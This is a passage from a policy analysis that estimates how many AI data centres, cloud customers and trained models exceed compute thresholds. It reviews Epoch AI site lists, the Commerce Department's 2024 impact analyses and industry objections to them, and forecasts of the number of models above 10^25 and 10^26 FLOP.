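Lists of actual sites provide a check on the limit estimated from chip supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers public data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1 percent of the performance of the most powerful system at the time. The most powerful in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, whose 200,000 chips could perform 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit, twice the threshold.

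Colossus was probably the first known site to pass the threshold. Epoch AI dates its growth from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents to February 2025. Until then the record was 100,000, which comes to 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, just short of the threshold. At 8-bit precision, Google's site at Papillion had already passed the threshold in August 2024 with 80,000 H100-equivalents.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of global AI supercomputer performance and about half of the systems used in the 25 largest known training runs.

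Epoch AI's current list has better coverage, with 99 data centres that have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five with the most computing power all pass the threshold easily.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Multiple of 10^20 operations per second, 16-bit | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 14.6 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 10.1 | OpenAI |
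| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 8.1 | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 7.6 | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 7.6 | Unclear |

The power figures allow a rough estimate for the other 94 sites. The top five average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so a site needs about 92 megawatts to reach the threshold. The other 94 have 11.3 gigawatts in total, and none has more than the 636 megawatts at Fairwater Atlanta. If each site is smaller than the one ranked above it by the same percentage, about 40 of the 99 reach the threshold at 16-bit precision and about 53 at 8-bit. These counts depend on the assumed pattern of sizes. If there were a few more very large sites and many just below 92 megawatts, as few as ten sites could reach the threshold with the same total power.

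Some sites exceed the threshold at one precision but not at the other. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered its estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. The new estimate equals about 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision and 8 × 10^19 at 16-bit.

The site estimates also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in early November, while the newer list puts it at 1,246 megawatts.

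Epoch AI estimates that its list covers 45 percent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. The worldwide number of large sites is probably lower than the 89 obtained by dividing 40 sites by 0.45. Large sites are easier to find through news reports, building permits and satellite images, so much of the missing capacity is likely to be in sites under 100 megawatts. Some large sites could still be missing, since Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can house tens of thousands of its AI chips without the visible cooling equipment that helps identify other data centres.

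### Why sites are not customers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only known outside customers of the five largest sites. Anthropic rents at two of the sites, and another, Prometheus, serves its owner. A site's user is often secret, and Epoch AI sometimes cannot identify it even when it knows the site's size and owner. Public-sector systems, which made up less than a fifth of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' data in 2025, may have thousands of users and no cloud customers.

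A site may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI groups buildings into one site if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. The 2023 order's threshold applied only to machines connected by fast networking within one data centre, so a site's total capacity could exceed it even if none of its clusters did.

One site can also hold many customers. If a provider divided 100,000 H100s equally among 100 customers, each would use about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40 percent utilisation. All 100 would exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but each would have only about a hundredth of the chips needed for a cluster of 10^20 operations per second. The whole site would fall just short of that cluster threshold, so a count of sites above it would miss all 100 customers.

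## What government impact analyses counted

Before a US agency adopts a rule, it usually has to estimate how many firms the rule will affect and what it will cost them. In two such impact analyses published in 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that its January cloud proposal would affect 25 to 1,837 firms and that its September reporting proposal would affect zero to 15.

An impact analysis counts the parties that a rule would require to act, which in the cloud proposal were the providers, so neither range estimates the number of large cloud customers. The number of customers mattered only because each new customer would create work for a provider. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left out the rule's cost to foreign resellers, even though they would have had to run their own identity checks, because that cost would fall on foreign firms.

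### From 25 providers to 1,837

For its lower estimate, BIS counted about 25 IaaS providers that operate in the United States and assumed they had no domestic resellers. For its upper estimate, it added all 1,812 US firms that the Census Bureau had classed as telecommunications resellers in 2020.

Firms in this category typically buy capacity on phone and data networks and resell it. BIS acknowledged that the rule would probably not affect most of them, since they do not resell cloud services. It used the whole category because all of them could, and it had no data on how many already did. The 1,837 figure is not a reliable maximum either, because a consultancy that resells cloud servers, for instance, could have a different industry code and be missing from the 1,812.

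The proposal applied to providers of any size. BIS considered exempting small firms but rejected the idea, reasoning that even a small firm's access could expose a whole network to attack. About 99 percent of the telecommunications resellers have 500 or fewer employees.

A rule about large AI customers could exclude nearly all of these firms. A provider needs about 800 H100s to have even one customer above 10^25 FLOP a year, and few small telecommunications resellers are likely to own that many. BIS also noted that four large providers dominate the market. This is a better guide to where the largest customers are than either end of its range, although specialised companies such as CoreWeave also serve several of them.

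The government also lacked customer data. BIS wrote that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers because providers hold that information and treat it as proprietary. Instead, it assumed that roughly half of US providers had at least one foreign reseller, with 25 and 75 percent as its low and high figures. It asked for comments on the assumption.

### Cost and hours by task

BIS divided the work into seven tasks. It priced an operations manager's time at $118 an hour and a lawyer's at $157, double the average wage for each job, to cover benefits and overhead. The table shows the hours per firm and the yearly cost for all firms together, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate.

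| Task | Hours per firm | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | 12, once | $3,004 | $397,308 |
| Developing an identification programme | 80, once | $25,122 | $2,307,484 |
| Checking new accounts | 33 to 330 a year | $77,880 | $71,532,780 |
| Updating the programme | 36 to 312 a year | $97,440 | $72,789,288 |
| Certifying it to the government | 13 to 29 a year | $34,580 | $6,644,429 |
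| Educating foreign resellers | 130, once | $13,082 | $2,883,744 |
| Reporting on resellers and training runs | 28 to 80 a year | $25,525 | $15,155,250 |
| Total | | $276,633 | $171,710,283 |

In its text, BIS gave the total as $270,672 to $171.7 million. The lower figure comes from a second version of the table, which uses a 3 percent discount rate, and the upper figure comes from the 7 percent version. Mixing the two rates makes a difference of only about $6,000.

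The high total is 621 times the low one, mainly because it includes telecommunications resellers. Counting 1,837 firms instead of 25 multiplies the cost by 73, while the higher assumptions about each firm multiply it by about 8.4. If only the 25 core providers had to comply, BIS's highest assumptions would give about $2.3 million a year. Nearly all of the $171.7 million therefore comes from resellers, most of which BIS expected the rule not to cover. For the high total, BIS also assumed that every firm would write its own identification programme, although the proposal let resellers adopt their supplier's programme and let providers apply for exemptions.

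BIS had to assume a customer count for only one task, checking new accounts. It assumed that each firm would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts subject to the rule each year, and that each check would take 20 minutes and cost about $39. It gave no basis for the range and applied it to firms of every size. This comes to 2,000 checks a year in the low case, where 20 of the 25 providers would need a new programme, and 1.84 million in the high case.

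These are new accounts of any size, including one opened to rent a single small server. An existing customer that grew from ten chips to 10,000 would not add to the number, even though a compute threshold is meant to identify such customers.

A separate law on paperwork required BIS to estimate the hours for the industry as a whole:

- 245,229 hours to learn about the rule and to develop and implement the programmes;
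- 84,494 hours a year to update and certify them;
- 127,328 hours to educate foreign resellers and process reports.

BIS based these totals on 897, 929 and 692 firms respectively. It got these numbers by taking midpoints rather than by counting firms; 929, for example, is halfway between 20 and 1,837. The 84,494 hours leave out some of the work in the cost table, because BIS's high cost estimate allows for three programme updates a year and its hours include only one. Including all three updates in the high case would raise the midpoint to about 181,000 hours.

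### Training-run reports

The cost estimate for the cloud proposal does not include a forecast of how many training-run reports providers would have filed. Such a forecast would have come close to an official count of large foreign cloud customers.

BIS's cost table puts reports on large training runs in the same row as the paperwork from foreign resellers. To estimate how many providers would do this work, BIS reused its assumption that 25 to 75 percent of providers had a foreign reseller, which gives 6 firms in the low case and 1,378 in the high case. It assumed each firm would spend 28 to 80 hours a year, regardless of how many large training runs it hosted. The estimate therefore leaves out providers that have foreign AI developers as customers but no foreign reseller.

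BIS could leave out the number of training runs because that number hardly affects the cost of reporting. It estimated that one report would take about 20 minutes, so 100 reports would take 33 hours across the industry and cost less than $4,000. The 20-minute estimate seems realistic only if the provider already knows that the customer's run qualifies. Finding out could take far longer, and BIS had not yet set the technical conditions that would decide which runs qualify.

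### The 500 notifications

One figure in the proposal looks more like a count of reports. BIS put the cost to the government at $409,200, based on 500 notifications, each reviewed by two staff members who would spend an average of ten hours each at $102.30 an hour. The multiplication gives a different result:

500 × 2 × 10 × $102.30 = $1,023,000.

The printed total would be right if each person spent four hours on a notification instead of ten. It also equals the cost of two people working roughly full time, at 2,000 hours a year each. BIS may have started from two full-time workers and added the other numbers afterwards, in which case the 500 had no effect on the total. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, web hosts and domain-name companies, also described the estimate as two full-time employees.

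BIS gave no source for the 500 and did not say what kind of notification it meant. Providers would have sent the government annual certifications of their programmes, or annual notifications if they were exempt, as well as reports on training runs. The certifications fit best, because 500 is within the range of 20 to 1,837 firms that BIS expected to certify.

Reports of training runs do not fit the figure of 500 well. When BIS published the proposal, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, the interim threshold in the 2023 executive order. Rahman and colleagues' list that spring had at most 167 models above even 10^23 operations, from US and foreign developers combined. Training runs outnumber released models, but 500 reportable runs a year by foreign customers of US providers would still have been improbable. The figure is not evidence that the government expected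 reports on 500 large foreign customers.

### The reporting proposal of September 2024

Unlike the cloud proposal, the September proposal set compute thresholds, one for training runs and one for clusters. According to the Federal Register, BIS believed that zero to 15 companies exceeded them at the time, all well-resourced technology companies.

BIS cited Rahman and colleagues' list of large models to support its statement that the 10^26 level exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". This explains the zero in its estimate but not the 15. BIS may have had better information than the public list, since in January 2024 it had sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning the most capable models. However, the proposal does not link the survey to the estimate.

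The estimate of zero was probably too low even then, because companies would also have had to report activities planned for the next six months. Grok-3, the first known model above 10^26, came out five months after the proposal, so xAI would probably have had to report it in the autumn of 2024. Google's Papillion site had also passed the cluster threshold the month before the proposal, if its computing power is calculated at 8-bit precision.

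The upper figure has proved more accurate. The five largest data centres in late 2026 have five different US owners, and Anthropic, which rents its chips, probably passed 10^26 operations with Claude Opus 4. If each of those sites works as a single cluster, at least six companies would have had to report by then. The true number must be higher, since dozens of smaller sites may also pass the cluster level, but the same few companies own many of them.

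The number of companies filing in any quarter could also have exceeded the number above the thresholds. A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report. If 15 companies had each filed every quarter, BIS would have received 60 notifications a year.

BIS expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, roughly a thousand times the 20 minutes it had allowed for a cloud provider's report on one training run. The companies would have had to report much more than a customer's name, including their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished models and how the models had performed in safety tests, all within 30 days of BIS's questions.

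| | Cloud proposal, January 2024 | Reporting proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to act | US cloud providers and their US resellers | US model developers and cluster owners |
| Compute level | None set | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 per second for a cluster |
| Affected firms | 25 to 1,837 | 0 to 15 |
| Main source for the range | A core group of providers and an industry category | BIS's own assessment, with reference to Epoch AI's list |
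| Yearly burden | $276,633 to $171.7 million | 5,000 hours |
| Customers assumed | 100 to 1,000 new accounts per firm | None |

The two ranges do not overlap, although both come from the same agency in the same year. The lack of a minimum compute level in the January proposal probably explains more of the gap than the fact that one proposal covered sellers of computing and the other its largest users. The firms with published evidence of renting more than 10^25 FLOP a year use only seven named providers. If the January proposal had applied only to providers with a customer of that size, BIS's count might have been closer to ten than to 1,837.

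Both proposals would also have missed some large customers. A US start-up that rented enough chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP would have been below the September threshold, and the January rule's reports would have covered only foreign customers. Even if both rules had taken effect, the government could not have counted the customers above 10^25 FLOP by adding up the filings.

### Objections to the duties

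Most of the industry's objections to the cloud proposal concerned what providers would have to do. In *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued that criminals would get past the checks with stolen identities or shell companies, while law-abiding foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. ITIF did not dispute BIS's counts or offer any of its own.

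CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, called the requirements costly and doubted they would work. It also argued that reporting on AI models would damage public trust in US providers. Amazon Web Services, the largest company known to have objected, made a similar case. It warned that the rule could push customers to foreign providers or to less secure machines on their own premises, as Friedman (2024) reported in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*.

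ITIF argued that a provider cannot tell foreign customers from domestic ones without checking both, because a foreign customer could claim to be American. BIS's text supports this, since it would have required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. The number of checks would then depend on all new accounts, not just foreign ones, although ITIF gave no figures.

ITIF also argued that malicious customers could keep their use just below a compute threshold. The number of customers above the threshold would then understate how many customers the rule was aimed at. An impact analysis based on past use would not reflect this, because customers had no reason to stay below the threshold before it existed.

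### Objections to the counts

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition disputed BIS's numbers directly. The table sets its main figures beside those of BIS.

| | BIS | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Affected firms | 25 to 1,837 | Over 17,000 in the closest industry category |
| New accounts a year | 100 to 1,000 per firm | Many orders of magnitude more |
| Cost of one check | $39 | $500 to $4,500 at banks |
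| Time for one check | 20 minutes | 31 to 210 days at banks |
| Setting up a programme | 80 hours, or $9,440 | At least a year of engineering and over $1 million for a smaller company |

The coalition called 25 an "implausibly small number" of providers and argued that BIS should have based its upper estimate on a different industry category, the one for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting. BIS nearly conceded the point in September, when it said the group containing this category best fit its reporting proposal, although that proposal covered different firms.

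At BIS's highest cost per firm, about $93,000 a year, 17,000 firms would pay $1.6 billion a year. But the coalition's count of 17,000 has the same weakness as the figure it criticised, because it covers a whole category, including data-processing firms that may not rent out any servers.

Whether 25 is too small depends on what the rule covers. The proposal included content delivery networks and proxy services, so it would certainly have affected more than 25 firms. A rule limited to providers of AI chips might well have affected fewer. The coalition wanted a narrower definition of cloud infrastructure, so its objection to the count was partly an argument for regulating fewer companies.

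For new accounts, the coalition cited nearly 200 million live websites. If each opened a new account with a US provider every year, the total would be 100,000 times BIS's low case but only about 100 times its high case. The real number must be much smaller, because most websites keep the same host from year to year and many use hosts outside the United States. The objection is therefore convincing against the low case but much weaker against the high one. The coalition also noted that the total would be several times larger if the rule covered virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location and have over a billion users.

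The bank figures come from a 2022 survey of global banks. At BIS's rate of $118 an hour, $500 to $4,500 would pay for about 4 to 38 hours of work, so most of the 31 to 210 days must be waiting time. A bank's review probably goes well beyond confirming a customer's identity, so it is a reasonable comparison for enhanced due diligence, whose cost BIS did not estimate, but a poor one for BIS's 20-minute check.

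The set-up cost may be the coalition's strongest point about money. The coalition's estimate comes from one of its own members, so it may be high, but BIS allowed only two weeks of a manager's time and nothing for software. If each of the 20 providers in the low case spent $1 million, the total would be $20 million. BIS estimated $188,800 for the same task before spreading the cost over ten years.

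These corrections would not change the number of large AI customers above any candidate threshold, even if the number of accounts were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The extra accounts would belong mostly to bloggers, small businesses and private users, who use far fewer than the 70,000 chip-hours needed for even 10^23 FLOP.

The coalition's comments on AI training are more relevant to a compute threshold. The coalition argued that, because BIS had not set its technical conditions, providers would have had to treat every foreign customer's work on any AI model as reportable. It also wrote that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers, and asked BIS to let providers rely on a customer's own statement about its training.

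The claim about monitoring is too broad because it does not hold for the largest AI customers. CoreWeave, for example, tracks training runs on its platform. A small web host may well be unable to identify a training run. A threshold in chip-hours would address the coalition's objection, but it would also flag some customers that do not train models.

### What became of the proposals

Neither proposal produced filings that could test these estimates. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the September proposal and for the training-run reports in the January one. The identity checks rested on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 at the end of his first term, so the revocation left their basis in place. Even so, no final rule had followed by March 2025.

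The rule would have given the government some of the data it lacked. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said providers would have had to report in their annual certifications how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and how many times they had refused to open an account. BIS also hoped to use the filings to estimate the cost of each certification.

The draft House bill of January 2026 asks for a percentage of customers, which Congress could convert into a number only if it also knew the total. Even then, it would need each customer's chip-hours to know how many exceeded a compute threshold.

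## Forecasts of how the counts will grow

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because training runs keep getting larger. A regulator who sets one for due diligence therefore needs a rough estimate of the count several years ahead. Kumar and Manning published a forecast for AI models in April 2025, and Epoch AI published another in May. Kumar and Manning start with the world's AI computing and divide it into training runs. Epoch AI starts with the number of notable models released each year and estimates how large each one will be.

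| Total models above | Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | – |
| 10^25 FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2025 | – | 10 |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2027 | – | 80 |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | End of 2029 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

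Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90 percent intervals. Epoch AI's ranges span a conservative scenario to an aggressive one, and it assigns no probability to either. Epoch AI also gives its totals for the start of a year, which the table lists as the end of the previous year.

### Dividing the world's compute into training runs

Kumar and Manning assume that the total computing available for AI grows about 4.1 times a year. They assign 40 percent of it, later falling to 30 percent, to training models that developers release. They draw the largest run's share of this training budget from a range of 5 to 50 percent and divide the rest among smaller runs.

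An "allocation gradient", k, determines how the smaller runs share the compute:

share of compute used by runs smaller than x times the largest = x^k.

Kumar and Manning use gradients from 0.9 to 1.1. With a gradient of 1, runs less than a tenth the size of the largest together account for a tenth of the compute, and runs less than half its size account for half.

Suppose developers spend 100 units of compute in a year on models they release, and the largest run takes 16. Sixteen percent is a reasonable central value because it is the geometric mean of 5 and 50 percent. With a gradient of 1, runs of more than 8 units use 50 units in total, runs of 1.6 to 8 units use 40, and smaller runs use the remaining 10. This is enough for about four runs above 8 units and ten between 1.6 and 8.

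The exact gradient hardly affects the number of runs within a factor of ten of the largest, which is 14.6 for a gradient of 0.9 and 14.1 for a gradient of 1.1. The gradient matters more at lower thresholds. The same two gradients give 56 and 34 runs within a factor of 1,000 of the largest.

### Why the totals rise faster than a straight line

With a gradient of 1, the division of compute reduces to a short formula. If M is the largest run of the year, s is its share of the training budget and T is the threshold, then

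new models above T ≈ ln(M/T) / s.

This simplifies Kumar and Manning's model but comes close to their medians. The table is based on the assumption that the largest run takes 16 percent of the budget, starts at Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and grows by a factor of 4.1 each year.

| Year | Largest run, FLOP | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 24 | 10 |
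| 2026 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 33 | 18 |
| 2027 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 42 | 27 |
| 2028 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 50 | 36 |

This gives totals of 81 models above 10^25 at the end of 2026 and 173 at the end of 2028, including the 24 known to exceed that threshold at the end of 2024. The published medians are 77 and 165. At 10^26, the totals are 28 and 91, and the published medians are 24 and 81.

The number of new models per year rises by about nine each year at both thresholds. Each time the largest run grows by a constant factor, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, which adds the same number of models to the annual count. The cumulative total therefore grows faster than linearly but more slowly than exponentially, as Kumar and Manning found in their full model.

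The formula also shows which assumptions matter. If compute grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, the total above 10^26 at the end of 2028 would fall from 91 to 73, a drop of only 20 percent. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of AI chips have grown at that rate since 2024. The rate may be too low for this purpose, because the leading developers have been increasing their share of the world's chips.

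Kumar and Manning assume that 40 and later 30 percent of AI compute trains released models, which looks high. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took about 7 percent of all cloud spending. If the true share were a quarter of what they assume, the largest run would be a quarter as big. At growth of 4.1 times a year, that would move the forecast dates back by about one year. Overestimating the share would matter less if they also underestimated total compute, because the two errors would partly cancel.

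The largest run's share has a much stronger effect. Doubling it from 16 to 32 percent while keeping the run the same size would halve the number of new models, because each would need twice as much of the budget. The evidence for this share is weak, so the range in the forecast covers a factor of ten.

### The test on 2020 to 2023

Kumar and Manning also ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the notable models known from that period. This test, called a retrodiction, checks whether the method would have given roughly the right counts for those years.

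The short formula allows a similar check for 2023. The largest training run that year was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. With a share of 16 percent, the formula predicts 10 new models above 10^25 FLOP and 39 above 10^23. Developers released only four notable models above 10^25. The number of notable models above 10^23 grew by 25, but Rahman and colleagues found 42 in a wider search, close to the predicted 39.

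Changing only the largest run's share of the budget cannot match both counts. A share of 40 percent would give the right number of models above 10^25 but only about 16 above 10^23. Matching four models above 10^25 and 42 above 10^23 would require a gradient of about 0.65, well outside the range of 0.9 to 1.1, with the largest run taking about 35 percent of the budget. One year with four models above 10^25 is weak evidence, but it suggests that the method may undercount models at the low thresholds, where small customers are most numerous.

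### Starting from the number of notable models

Epoch AI's forecast has six inputs. Epoch AI calculates the size of the largest run from the first three, which are the cost of the hardware, the computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. The other three are the projected number of notable models released each year, the projected number of those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the historical spread of model sizes as fractions of the largest run.

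Epoch AI starts with a cluster that cost about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. It puts the cost of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the server and network. At $36,000, the money buys about 83,000 chips. If each performs 495 trillion operations per second, half the maximum at 16-bit precision, then a run of 100 days gives

83,000 × 495 × 10^12 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

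This is reasonably close to Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI then projects each part forward. Speed per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and the longest runs get about 13 percent longer each year at first. Investment has historically grown by a factor of about three each year.

To estimate the other models in a given year, Epoch AI takes the spread of model sizes from 2010 to 2024 and scales it to the new largest run. It adjusts the spread so that the expected number of models falls within a factor of ten of that run. It then draws as many models from the adjusted spread as it expects developers to release, and counts those above each threshold. For example, if it expected 80 notable models in a year and 30 percent of the adjusted spread lay above 10^26, an average draw would contain 24 above that level.

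The three scenarios vary investment, the number of notable models and the number near the top.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, within a factor of ten of the largest | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 by the start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
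| First model above 10^28 | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing results discourage them from spending more. The number of notable models grows by only three or four a year. Past data give this linear growth some support, since a straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than an exponential curve does, although the exponential curve fits better if the data start in 2000.

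The aggressive scenario requires investors to expect trillions of dollars in revenue from automation. Its number of models near the top rests partly on staff judgement, because Epoch AI chose it to agree with a July 2024 survey of its staff, whose 90th-percentile forecasts averaged 25 models above 10^26 by 2026.

The median scenario assumes slower growth than the historical trends Epoch AI describes it as continuing. Investment rises from $3 billion to $200 billion in five years, growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If it tripled every year, it would exceed $700 billion. Epoch AI used about $300 billion in an earlier version, but reduced the figure after checking how much electricity all the training runs would need.

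In that check, training in the median scenario would need about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected for all AI by then. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts and up to $13 trillion of hardware. Epoch AI calls the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely, so its count of 528 models is a poor basis for planning unless a regulator wants to prepare for an extreme case.

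### How sensitive and how accurate the method is

Epoch AI tested each input by moving it from its lowest to its highest value while holding the others fixed. At first, the forecast number of models above 10^26 FLOP depends heavily on how many models are close in size to the largest run, since only those can pass the threshold. By 2030, this input hardly matters, because the largest runs will be far above 10^26 FLOP and most models that pass the threshold will be much smaller than the largest.

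The total number of models becomes more important over the same period, as 10^26 goes from an exceptional size to an average one. The historical spread matters throughout. Investment has a smaller effect, even though Epoch AI says the uncertainty in investment spans a factor of about 300 in 2030. The values in the scenarios differ by a factor of only 33. Chip efficiency and run length have little influence.

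Later work by Epoch AI suggests that the length of training runs matters more. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic and that the largest language models will reach this limit around 2027 (90 percent interval 2025 to 2029). Increases in run length have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If they stopped and the other sources of growth continued unchanged, training compute would grow about 2.8 times a year instead of 4.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

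Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 at the top four compute thresholds and was wrong by five models on average. With data up to 2019, before GPT-3 and the growth of large language models, the average error was 8.5 models.

An error of five models is small compared with a forecast of 235 but large compared with the 10 expected by the end of 2025. The test also gives no evidence about the investment figures in the scenarios, because for the test Epoch AI extrapolated the growth of training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment. The actual counts for 2024 were probably still incomplete in May 2025, and adding late-reported models could change the measured error in either direction.

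### Where the forecasts disagree

The two forecasts nearly agree on how many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30, but they diverge later. Epoch AI projects 80 models by the end of 2027, while Kumar and Manning project 81 by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning make similar assumptions about the largest run's share of all training compute. The share is about 20 percent in Epoch AI's median scenario, and the central value in Kumar and Manning's range is 16 percent.

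The difference comes from the smaller runs. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest and, with their gradient of about 1, similar numbers in each tenfold band below that. Epoch AI expects fewer models at the top, about eight in 2027 if we work back from its figure of 11 in 2030 at its growth rate of 11 percent a year. But it expects many more in the lower bands, and its total number of models grows by 18 percent a year. Once the largest runs are far above 10^26, these smaller models make up most of the count.

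The 2023 figures fit Epoch AI's forecast better on this point, since there were more models in the lower bands than Kumar and Manning's gradient implies. Epoch AI's forecast could still be too low, because it includes only notable models with a compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that the total number of models could be four times higher or more at levels two to three orders of magnitude below the largest run. In the median scenario, 10^26 will be that far below the largest run by 2030, so the 235 notable models could be part of a total approaching 1,000.

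Neither count would necessarily match the number of models under a particular law. Epoch AI does not count a further-trained version of a model separately, but it cites guidelines for the EU AI Act that treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Few modifications have been so large, but according to Transformer, the cost of training after the original run has grown and is becoming comparable to that of the original run. If that continues, regulators could face many more distinct models than either forecast predicts.

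### The forecasts against the known models

As of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is one of three models thought to exceed 10^26 FLOP, along with Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI had forecast 10 such models by the end of 2025 and about 30 by the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning's lower limit for the end of 2026 is 12.

| Forecast for end of 2026 | Median | Range | Known models |
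|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | 77 | 51 to 119 | 33, none newer than about May 2025 |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | 24 | 12 to 38 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26 | About 30 | 10 to 80 | 3 |

The forecast for 10^25 looks sound. Epoch AI estimated that two new models a month appeared in 2024. At that pace, the count would have risen from 33 to about 71 by the end of 2026, which is inside the interval. Just one new model a month since the list stopped would be enough to reach the interval's lower limit of 51. The short formula also predicts 10 new models for the first five months of 2025, and the published totals rose by nine.

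The forecasts for 10^26 are harder to judge because the low count has two possible causes. Developers may have trained fewer large models than expected, or they may not have disclosed enough for anyone to estimate the compute.

There is good evidence that developers trained fewer very large models in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, which itself used less than 10^26 FLOP. Transformer explains that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 chips for months. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the time and also needed them for its users and experiments. Developers had also found that they could improve existing models more cheaply by training them to reason. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a new run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Epoch AI's median forecast was that the first models trained with 10^27 FLOP would appear in early 2026, about a year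 after the first above 10^26.

A one-year delay would explain much of the gap. It would lower Epoch AI's median for the end of 2026 from about 30 to 10, and the short formula's total from 28 to about 10, though both would still be well above three.

Missing information probably accounts for much of the rest. The 32,000 H100s needed to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would have been less than 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and under 3 percent of Anthropic's. According to a December 2025 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, it would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week.

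Capacity alone does not prove that developers used it this way. But in September 2026, Epoch AI ranked three 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at the top of its capabilities index, and none is on its list of models above 10^25. It would be surprising if all three had used less compute than GPT-4, so their absence is probably due to limited disclosure more than to small size.

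The usual correction for missing data is too small at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI expected 88 notable models in 2025, of which 61 would have a compute estimate. Scaling up three known models by the same ratio gives only about four. But the leading developers publish the fewest details, so the share of models without an estimate is likely to be much larger at 10^26 FLOP than among notable models in general.

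Most likely, both forecasts were too high for 2025, and undisclosed models account for most of the apparent shortfall in 2026. Only the developers could confirm this. The cloud providers that rented them the chips could help, but billing records would not separate a single large run from the many experiments around it.

### Thresholds that rise with the largest run

A regulator could avoid a growing count by setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run to date. Such a frontier-relative threshold rises as runs get larger. A threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP after Grok-3's release.

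Kumar and Manning find that this definition would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. The number is stable because it depends on how developers divide their compute and not on the total. If the largest run uses 16 percent of the training budget and the gradient is 1, then 90 percent of the budget goes to runs within a factor of ten of the largest. The average run in that band is 0.39 times the size of the largest, so the number that fits is

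0.90 / (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14.

If every run grew fourfold, the threshold would too, and the number would not change. The range is wide because the share is uncertain. About 46 models would fit at a share of 5 percent, but only about five at 50 percent.

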